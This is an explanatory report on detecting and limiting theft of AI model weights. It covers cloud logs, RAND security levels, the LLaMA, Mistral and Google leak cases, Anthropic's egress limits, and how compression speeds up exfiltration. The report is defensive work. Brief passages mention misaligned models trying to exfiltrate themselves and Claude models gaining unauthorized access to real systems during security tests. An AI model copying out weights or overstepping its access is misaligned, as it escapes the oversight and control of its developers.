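# Detecting unauthorized copying of AI model weights at cloud and compute providers

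## Model weights and what a cloud provider can see

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model, so developers of the most capable systems keep them secret. Security specialists call the unauthorized transfer of such data exfiltration. Many developers train and serve their models on machines owned by a large cloud company or a smaller firm that rents out AI chips. A thief would have to move the files through the storage and networks that these compute providers run. A thief without chips would also need a compute provider to run the stolen copy.

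A model's file size is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up, so a trillion weights fill one terabyte at one byte each and two terabytes at two bytes each. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. It said this helps defenders, because large files are harder to copy unnoticed. By contrast, some training know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as RAND notes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), and no network record will show it.

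Theft is attractive because so much of a model's cost is in training. RAND's 2024 report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) once the model is trained. The theft is also hard to undo, because the developer can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. Even if it fixes the security flaw and dismisses the employee involved, the copy will still run, without the developer's filters or its power to ban users. The copy loses value mainly as newer models overtake it.

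### Where the copies are

A developer usually has more than one copy of the weights to protect. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service for customers, and installations where another organization runs the model. During training, the cluster frequently saves snapshots of the weights to storage so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. Some training runs now span several sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of Microsoft, which links data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cable.

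Serving the model creates more copies. An inference server, the machine that uses the weights to answer users, has to load them into fast memory beside its chips, and a popular service needs many such servers. If a partner cloud hosts the model, its servers hold the weights too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) singles out inference servers because providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centers, so these servers can't be sealed off.

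Lisa Thiergart, lead author of a draft security standard discussed below, said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though Thiergart expected that to become rarer. Because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, RAND treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

### What each party can see

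Cloud providers keep extensive records of what customers do, for billing and repairs as much as for security. Access logs record each time an account reads a file. Network flow records show which machines exchanged data with each other, when, and how many bytes, but not the content. Identity logs record sign-ins and the issuing of keys. Control-plane logs record commands that create or change resources, such as a new virtual machine or a new permission on a storage folder. Bills also record usage, because providers commonly charge by the gigabyte for egress (data leaving their network) and by the hour for chips.

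Copying can be detected at five stages. In the table, the source side is where the weights are copied from, and the destination side is where the copy ends up.

| Stage | Developer | Source-side provider | Destination-side provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the files | Yes: access logs, identity logs | Partly: often holds the same logs, but does not know who should be reading | No |
| Movement inside the network | Yes, if it collects flow records | Yes: flow records from its own equipment | No |
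| Departure from the network | Yes: flow records, gateway logs, egress charges | Yes: flow records at its border, billing | No |
| Arrival at a new host | No | At most the address the data went to | Yes: incoming flow records, storage use, control-plane logs |
| Running there | No, unless the model turns up in public | No | Partly: chip rental, identity logs and billing, but usually not which model |

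Access to the weight files is the earliest signal, and the developer is best placed to judge it, because only the developer knows whether an employee had a reason to open those files that day. But the records may be missing, because customers of the large clouds generally have to turn on logging of individual reads themselves.

Data transfers inside the network are much harder to judge. Machines in a training cluster constantly exchange enormous volumes of data, and a terabyte passing from storage to a server can be part of an ordinary restart. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the scale and speed of AI data centers make monitoring, logging and real-time detection very difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that methods that work in office networks may be infeasible at the data rates AI requires.

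Suspicious transfers are easier to spot when data leaves the network, because there are far fewer legitimate reasons to send a terabyte out than to move it around inside. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its volume. Guo and Tomlinson describe dedicated data transfer nodes, which are machines that carry bulk data in and out, and call security monitoring and logging on them essential. Some high-security sites can also set an egress limit on their gateways, which caps how much data leaves in a given time.

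Once the files leave its network, the developer can no longer track them. The destination provider sees a customer upload a terabyte and rent some chips, as a customer running a freely downloadable model would. It could learn more from know-your-customer checks on who is renting, or from attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what is running. If the thief owns the chips, there is no destination provider. Sometimes the same provider serves both the developer and the thief, so it has records of the whole transfer, split between two customers' accounts.

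Giving providers a closer look reduces privacy, which is part of what they sell. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which the model's owner wants to shield the weights, the cloud's other customers want their data kept private, and the operator has to protect the data center from malicious code. Hardware that hides memory from the operator protects the weights from the operator's own staff, but it also hides some of what the operator might have noticed.

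### Intruders, insiders and AI agents

An outside intruder must first gain access, for example by exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password, which gives defenders a chance to notice something before anyone touches the weights. That chance shrinks once the intruder has a valid account. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes an October 2026 case involving Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. According to Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never fired. Theft of weights would be hard to detect for the same reason, because the log would show a permitted account reading files it is allowed to read.

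An insider is a person with legitimate access who works for the developer, its cloud provider or a partner. Insiders start with a working account and often know where the files are and who checks the logs. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

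An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line. It starts with whatever account and tools the developer gave it for its task. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders because they act autonomously. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a distinct form of insider threat, in which a model might try to exfiltrate itself because someone has compromised it or because it is misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend). They leave defenses specific to misaligned AI to later versions, reasoning that defenses against hostile states substantially overlap with what is needed. An agent has no building pass or memory stick, and its commands run through software that lets the developer log them all, but it can work faster than a person can read those logs.

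### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that bear on noticing or slowing a copy |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access log or audit trail |
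| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies across the company network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Output rate limits and log protection built into hardware |
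| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network for stored weights |

RAND's levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. The experts disagreed strongly about limits on output rates, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to normal business. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, not a complete standard, so placing a company on the scale takes judgment. It also wrote them for AI developers, so they are little help to a cloud provider trying to tell whether a new customer is running somebody else's model.

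The levels have nonetheless become the common way to discuss the subject. Rinberg and colleagues present their detection method as a step from SL3 to SL4. A July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on SL5. In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Relaying that report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. The difference matters because protection against insiders begins at level 3.

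In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants the option to be ready by 2028 or 2029, so that developers could adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the group's standard, drafted by Thiergart and colleagues, acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic. Under the draft, developers would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated zones inside a network with no outside connection. They would physically limit the bandwidth at each enclave's edge so that the weights could not get out even if every other defense failed. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. The draft says these restrictions might make training across distant sites infeasible. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that ordinary AI data centers still lacked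 established security standards.

### Detection, prevention and response

Prevention stops or slows a copy. Detection means that a person or program identifies the copying in the records. Response is what people then do about it, such as cutting a connection or revoking an account. A file of size $S$ leaving at rate $R$ takes $S/R$ to copy, so an alarm can save the weights only if detection and response together take less time than that.

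Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over 13 minutes. If an alarm sounds after five minutes and the engineer on duty needs another half hour to confirm it and cut the connection, the thief will have had a complete copy for more than 20 minutes by then. If outflow is capped at 1,000 gigabytes a day, the same response stops the transfer after about 24 gigabytes, or 2.4% of the file.

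Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by duration in much the same way. A fast theft is over before people can intervene, one that takes days or weeks leaves time to respond, and one that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. Even diligent operators may respond slowly, because shutting down part of an AI data center wastes expensive computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this complicates the decision to contain an incident. Frequent false alarms make that decision harder still.

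A second intrusion at Fireworks in October 2026 shows that prompt detection may do little to protect model weights. Criminals broke into an outside cloud that hosted the company's research machines, and on October 24 they used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorized workload, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks detected the intrusion and dealt with it the same day, according to the company bulletin reported in 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. The data exposed in the October breaches still included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

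## Leaks and thefts by people with legitimate access

Meta and the French company Mistral each lost control of a model after giving its weights to outsiders they had chosen. At Google, an engineer spent almost a year copying confidential AI documents to a personal account. In all three cases, someone who was allowed to have the files seems to have leaked or copied them, so these cases are a hard test for any signal in a provider's records.

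### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. OpenAI and Google gave access to their newest models only through online services, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights to their own machines. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta promised to consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models in early March, and the link spread quickly. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no single host can withdraw it.

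The post itself revealed the leak. It appeared within days of the announcement, as the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) noted in a June letter to Meta's chief executive. Neither Vice nor CyberScoop mentions an earlier alarm at Meta, and one was unlikely because Meta's servers had sent the files to someone on the approved list, and the leaker then shared them from a machine that Meta probably did not run.

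Meta did have one possible sign of the leak on its own servers. The AI researcher Shawn Presser, who published an interview transcript as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent and found among its files the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and ran at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to download all four models (about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight) in around 18 minutes. Presser posted about the link online, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Many strangers suddenly using one researcher's link is easy to detect, but Presser doesn't say whether Meta noticed the traffic or just read the posts. The shutdown had little effect because the torrent didn't depend on Meta's servers, and 90 minutes later Presser had a full copy on another company's cloud storage.

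Meta also sent takedown requests, but it is debatable how much of a security failure the leak was. The senators wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", and asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own machines. Meta defended its approach and said it would not give up open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). The company had therefore accepted much of this risk in advance, so the leak is weak evidence about what happens when a developer tries hard to keep its weights secret.

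### Mistral's early-access model

Mistral's leak also became known through a public post. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model labeled miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. An anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users then tried to work out its origin. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and did surprisingly well on benchmarks, and some people suspected Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

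A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had retrained this old model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. Mensch said the leaked version was quantized (its weights were stored at lower precision, which takes less space) and watermarked (it carried an identifying mark).

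The attribution rests on Mensch's word, and the press accounts don't name the customer or the employee, or mention any alert. The customer presumably had the files on its own or rented machines, so only the customer or its cloud provider could have raised a warning, and neither would necessarily have known that uploading the files to Hugging Face was forbidden. Mistral apparently had no plans to get the model removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch's only comment on the Hugging Face page was that the poster "might consider attribution". This case therefore doesn't show whether a host that acted quickly could have contained the leak.

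Both models are also small by current standards. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, a small fraction of a frontier model's size. Both leaks are therefore weak evidence about whether a provider would notice several terabytes leaving.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip documents

Linwei Ding took technical documents from Google, not model weights. He joined the company in 2019, and his work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers gave him access to confidential material about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The trade secrets among them concerned Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of those chips, and a custom network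 card.

Google logged employees' transfers to outside storage services and ran a data loss prevention system that monitored certain transfers in and out of its network. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed these access records. Prosecutors wrote that Ding handled the files in a way that helped him evade immediate detection, and that a coworker helped make it look as though he was in the office when he was in China. He also took few files at a time, about three a day on average.

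Google's monitoring eventually raised an alarm after Ding uploaded more files on December 2, 2023, this time from China and to a second personal account. By December 8, an investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier files.

Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned, on about December 29, that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access and searched his past network activity, which revealed the uploads about 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last. The monitoring had flagged the December upload within six days.

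I think the more useful lesson comes from the three weeks after December 8. Records of Ding's earlier uploads already existed that day, so a search of his history might have found them, but he kept his network access until late December. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he downloaded the material to his personal computer that same month.

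Google also hosted the account that received the files, but the indictment describes no check on that account before late December. The FBI examined the contents of both personal accounts under a search warrant in January 2024.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former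 Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing as of October, when the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Telling misuse from ordinary work

Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to people whose jobs related to them. Both could be true, since prosecutors counted only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Either way, Ding had permission to open the documents, so a rule that flags unauthorized readers would have missed him.

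The alternative is to flag unusual behavior by authorized people, and here the rarity of theft causes trouble. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 500 people can read the weights and that a detector judges each person's activity on each of 250 working days a year. That makes $N = 125{,}000$ person-days. If someone steals the weights on just one of them, the detector catches a theft with probability $d$, and its false alarm rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is about

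$$\frac{d}{d + fN}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, the detector raises around 1,250 false alarms a year, or five every working day, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. Staff who investigate five innocent colleagues a day will probably start closing cases quickly. Reducing $f$ to 0.001 would still leave 125 false alarms a year. If only 20 people had access, the original detector would raise about 50 a year, roughly one a week, which a small team could investigate properly. This seems to me the best argument for cutting access to the low tens of people, as experts recommended to RAND, though it doesn't answer the objection that such a cut would get in the way of research.

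Two-person approval requires a second authorized person to agree to a request before the system releases the weights, so a lone insider has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Anthropic uses this control alongside its limits on outgoing data. The request can also record a purpose, destination and time, which a monitoring program can compare with the actual transfer. A transfer without a matching approval is much more suspicious than one that is merely large.

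Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person checks the request carefully. Ding's coworker told Google that Ding had asked for help with his badge, and if one employee will do that as a favor, another may approve a plausible request without reading it. Requiring approval would also have been impractical for documents that thousands of people open for their work. It is more practical for weights, since most researchers can use a model without handling its files. In this respect, the Ding case probably makes insider theft of weights look harder to prevent than it has to be.

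Requiring a second person's approval would have helped Meta and Mistral only if that person had refused, because both companies had already agreed to hand over the files. The senators raised the option of letting outsiders query or study the model on machines the developer controls, which would have kept both approval and logging useful.

Logs are mainly useful for investigating a theft after it has happened. Once Google had a reason to search its logs, it could reconstruct almost a year of uploads. This only works if a company keeps its logs long enough. If Google had deleted them after 12 months, a search on December 29, 2023 would have missed everything before the end of December 2022, more than seven of the eleven months of copying. The logs also need to be protected from editing by insiders, especially the engineers who run the systems that produce them.

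### Tracing a leaked copy

A developer that gives weights to several customers can make each copy slightly different and keep a list of who received which. For example, it might adjust a chosen set of weights by amounts too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. Ten yes-or-no differences are enough to tell 1,024 recipients apart, though a practical mark would repeat them many times in case compressing or retraining the model erases some. If a copy turns up in public, the developer reads the pattern and looks it up on the list.

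Mensch described the Mistral copy as watermarked, which fits this scheme, but he did not say whether the mark was unique to one customer or whether Mistral used it to identify the source. A mark shared by every copy would prove only that the model was Mistral's.

In the LLaMA case, the identifying item was apparently the download link that the leaker left in the torrent. Presser expected Meta to find the leaker by checking that link against the ones it had issued. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes a unique identifier code that Meta had included to track down leakers. Neither account comes from Meta. Tracing can identify a leaker but cannot recall the copies, and the magazine noted that the torrent was still available days later.

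Tracing has other limits. A mark identifies who received the copy, but the recipient may be the victim of a theft rather than the leaker. Someone who takes the developer's master files gets a copy with no recipient's mark, unless the storage system adds one each time it releases the weights. The developer also has to obtain the stolen copy, or at least be able to query it, to look for a mark, and that may never happen if the thief runs the model privately. The main benefit of tracing is probably deterrence, since a customer who knows its copy is traceable has a reason to guard it.

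### Cases that never come to light

Each of these cases became known through something the person did in public. Two people posted the weights on the internet, and Ding pitched a startup to investors. An insider who kept quiet would have given no such sign, so the cases don't show that insiders eventually get caught or that providers' records rarely matter. Three public cases are as consistent with 300 thefts, of which 1% became public, as with three thefts that all did.

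The public record also includes a more recent theft from Mistral, although the thieves were outside hackers. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that in May 2026 a group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach. Thieves who want a buyer have to advertise, so their thefts are more likely to become public than those of a government that wants a model for its own use. Known cases of copying by AI agents, such as the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, may also be unrepresentative because they include only those that came to light.

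The filter also hides successes. If Ding had uploaded only the December files, the matter might have ended with his signed statement, and the public would probably never have heard that Google's monitoring worked. Companies have little reason to announce that they stopped an employee, so the public record may understate how often detection succeeds. We can't tell from the outside which of the two errors is larger.

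Ding's case alone shows that most of a clumsy theft can go unnoticed for well over a year, even at one of the world's largest technology companies. Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. I expect a more careful insider would have gone undetected for at least as long against the same controls, though not necessarily with files as large as model weights.

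A developer could estimate how often copying goes unnoticed by having trusted staff carry out simulated thefts without warning the security team, then counting how many the team catches. If the team caught 12 out of 20, that would suggest a detection rate of around 60%, but only for thefts that resemble the simulated ones.

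## Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

To catch Linwei Ding, Google had to distinguish his uploads from those of honest colleagues. A limit on outgoing data requires no such judgment, because it slows every large transfer, whoever starts it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

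### The May 2025 measures

ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to what the company's models can do. The trigger in this case was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had this ability but adopted the standard as a precaution. The security part required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

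Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls and said that many of them followed the practice of other security-conscious companies. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of them in more detail. Employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only software on an approved list, a control known as allowlisting. Automated alerts draw on centralized logs, and decoys help expose intruders. Anthropic had said in October 2024 that the decoys would include fake model weights. Decoys should cause few false alarms, since an honest employee has almost no reason to open one.

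Anthropic limited egress bandwidth from the environments that hold the weights, a control it described as more unusual and experimental. It called the limit "preliminary" and did not give the permitted rate. It expected to lower the rate over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

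Bandwidth limits do not appear in the October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls, so Anthropic probably added them during the following seven months. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research had already published a version of the idea for inference servers in February 2024. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed capping the total data these servers may upload. A strict enough cap would keep the weights inside even if an attacker fully controlled the servers, while still letting customers get their answers. A looser cap would still force the attacker to use a large share of the outgoing bandwidth.

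Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, pointed out that such proposals assume perfect physical security. Guarding a data center's internet connection is not enough if weights can leave physically, for example on a hard drive.

### Transfer time and response time

One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send out at a limit of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 9.3 days at a limit of 10 megabits per second.

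Whether 2.2 hours is long enough depends on how quickly defenders respond, and a 2026 incident at Anthropic provides one real example. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labeling firms had obtained a key that let them use Claude models beyond their assigned work. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks by then. The table applies both delays to a hypothetical theft of weights, taking "several weeks" as three.

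| Permitted rate | Time to send 1 TB | Sent in 90 minutes | Sent in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 675 GB | 227 TB |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 67.5 GB | 22.7 TB |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 6.75 GB | 2.3 TB |

If an alarm sounds as soon as the transfer starts and responders stop it 90 minutes later, the thief gets about two-thirds of the file at the fastest rate in the table and less than 1% at the slowest. If nobody notices for three weeks, the thief gets the whole file even at the slowest rate. A low rate limit therefore gives little protection unless a detector catches the transfer within days.

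A developer can also base the limit on how quickly it can respond to a theft. If it is confident of noticing and stopping one within three days, it should limit outgoing data to well below 31 megabits per second, the approximate rate at which a one-terabyte model could be copied out in that time.

### Caps, alarms and approved destinations

A patient thief may accept a slow rate, so operators have reason to add other controls, such as a cap on the total sent over a longer period. If a research cluster could send only 200 gigabytes a month without approval, copying out a two-terabyte model would take ten months, by which time a newer model might have replaced it. The cap has to count all the machines together, because a thousand servers each allowed one gigabyte a day could send a terabyte in a day.

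An alarm on unusual volume compares current traffic with the normal level for that machine or site. Anthropic says its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Such alarms work best where legitimate traffic is small and steady. If a busy service normally sends a terabyte a day and its alarm goes off only when traffic is more than 10% above normal, an extra 100 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte over ten days, would not trigger it. On a research cluster that normally sends almost nothing, a few extra gigabytes would stand out.

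The gateway can use a list of approved destinations and refuse connections to every other address. This can stop even a small transfer, and the refused attempt leaves a record. The list has to be narrow, because approving a large cloud's entire storage service would also approve accounts that anyone can open there. Ding, for example, sent files to personal accounts on Google's own cloud. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a further control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

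### The traffic a limit has to let through

Developers can't just set the lowest possible limit on outgoing data, because they have legitimate reasons to move terabytes. Training across several sites requires constant exchange between them, and backups copy snapshots of the weights elsewhere. When a developer releases a model through a partner cloud, it has to send that partner the weights themselves. Scheduled transfers have known destinations and times, so a developer can approve each one and keep the limit in place for everything else.

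Traffic to customers is harder to accommodate because it never stops and goes to anyone who pays. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, and that a frontier model is about the same size. Sending that much text takes an average of 93 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would block roughly nine-tenths of the answers. A limit just high enough to serve customers would let the whole model out in about a day.

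These figures could easily be off by several times in either direction. A reader who commented on the article estimated both quantities at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting the text sent by a single data center. The ratio between them matters more than either one, and Greenblatt had also thought it reasonably likely that a company's total outflow and its weights would be similar in size. The limit also has to be higher than the average outflow so that the service can handle busy hours, and a thief could use the spare capacity whenever customers are not using it.

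Shrinking the legitimate traffic would allow a lower limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compress the model's answers before they leave the protected servers and restore them outside. On collections of real chatbot conversations, a language model used as a compressor cut the text to about 18% of its original size, and versions specialized by subject cut it to about 9%. Copying the weights out would then take five to ten days instead of one, and the average traffic would fall to between 8 and 17 megabits per second. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly could raise the time to about 20 days, judging by tests on mathematics and coding problems. In an experimental scheme, a weaker model outside sends yes-or-no questions to the protected one. This would raise the time to 250 days if it worked every time, but it recovers the right answer for only some problems.

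All of this concerns services that generate text. Services that generate images, speech or video send far more data per customer, so a limit high enough for their normal traffic would also let a thief send out much more data.

A limit on outgoing data also has to cover every connection through which data can leave. Besides the main internet gateway, a developer may have links to partner clouds, backup systems, outside logging services and remote access for engineers, and one forgotten connection can make the limits on all the others useless. Anthropic called its egress controls a "forcing function" for learning how data leaves its systems, and said this had already helped its detection and response. In May 2025 it still had to resolve exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. An inventory of outgoing connections may be as useful as the limit itself, since a security team can't watch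 a connection it doesn't know about.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access that it was not supposed to have. The environment was outside Anthropic's network, so Anthropic's limits on outgoing data did not apply. Anthropic did not find the incidents until July 2026, when it investigated after a disclosure from OpenAI. No weights leaked, and Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the incidents.

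### How compression changes the arithmetic

The transfer times so far assume a fixed file size, which a thief could reduce by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, compared with up to about four in ordinary use. In their model of a theft from an inference server, this cut the transfer from months to days. At 10 megabits per second, the terabyte in the table would take about 14 hours to transfer instead of 9.3 days if compressed by a factor of 16, and 2.2 hours if compressed by a factor of 100.

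The evidence is much better for the lower end of that range. The factor of 16 comes from a small model with 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at a factor of about ten, though the researchers used far less computing to restore its quality. The most extreme figures are based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and the researchers did not run full evaluations of that model. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. Setting a limit on the assumption that a thief must move the full file would still be unwise.

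Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that a theft goes unnoticed. If the defenders have a probability $p$ of detecting it on any given day and it takes $T$ days, the thief escapes detection with probability

$$(1-p)^T.$$

If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting a theft each day, a 100-day theft would succeed less than 1% of the time. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would shorten the theft to about six days, and it would then succeed about 73% of the time. The paper assumes a daily chance of only 0.1%, at which even the 100-day theft would succeed about 90% of the time. Compression therefore helps a thief most when the defender's monitoring is good enough to catch slow thefts but not fast ones. The formula treats the daily chance as fixed, although a more active thief would presumably be easier to notice. The researchers list this among its limitations.

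They tested three defenses that alter the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, appeared to protect individual layers weakly, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder. The researchers preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that records when and where a copy was held. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and its message survived ordinary further training intact. They did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. Like the marks that could identify a leaking customer, it helps only after the theft.

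Brown and colleagues call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective network defenses. They already assume such limits when modeling transfer times, and theft could be far easier without them. They also suggest limiting transfers inside the data center, so that the servers holding a language model send only text to separate machines that produce speech or images. The large data flows to customers would then come from machines that don't hold the main model's weights.

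### Anthropic's controls and policy since 2025

By February 2026 Anthropic was describing its weights as "multi-terabyte", and transfer time increases in proportion to size. The Risk Report of that month lists the bandwidth limits first among its notable controls for protecting weights. It also describes two other measures: privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. The second measure is meant to stop a thief from using stolen passwords and keys outside those locations.

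On August 31, 2026, Anthropic reported that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It also reported cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Both changes were part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, for which Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Under default blocking, a connection that somebody overlooked fails, and whoever needs it has to ask for an exception. Data can still leave through these exceptions, so the protection depends on how many there are and how much data each one lets through. Anthropic did not publish those numbers.

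The written commitment has become less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, commits the company to maintaining or improving on the ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid for future levels of capability and now prefers to set goals and report on its measures every three to six months. For AI that can automate the work of Anthropic's researchers, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 across the industry, but the company does not commit to reaching that level alone. This flexibility makes sense for a control that Anthropic called experimental, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the egress limit has become tighter or looser since 2025.

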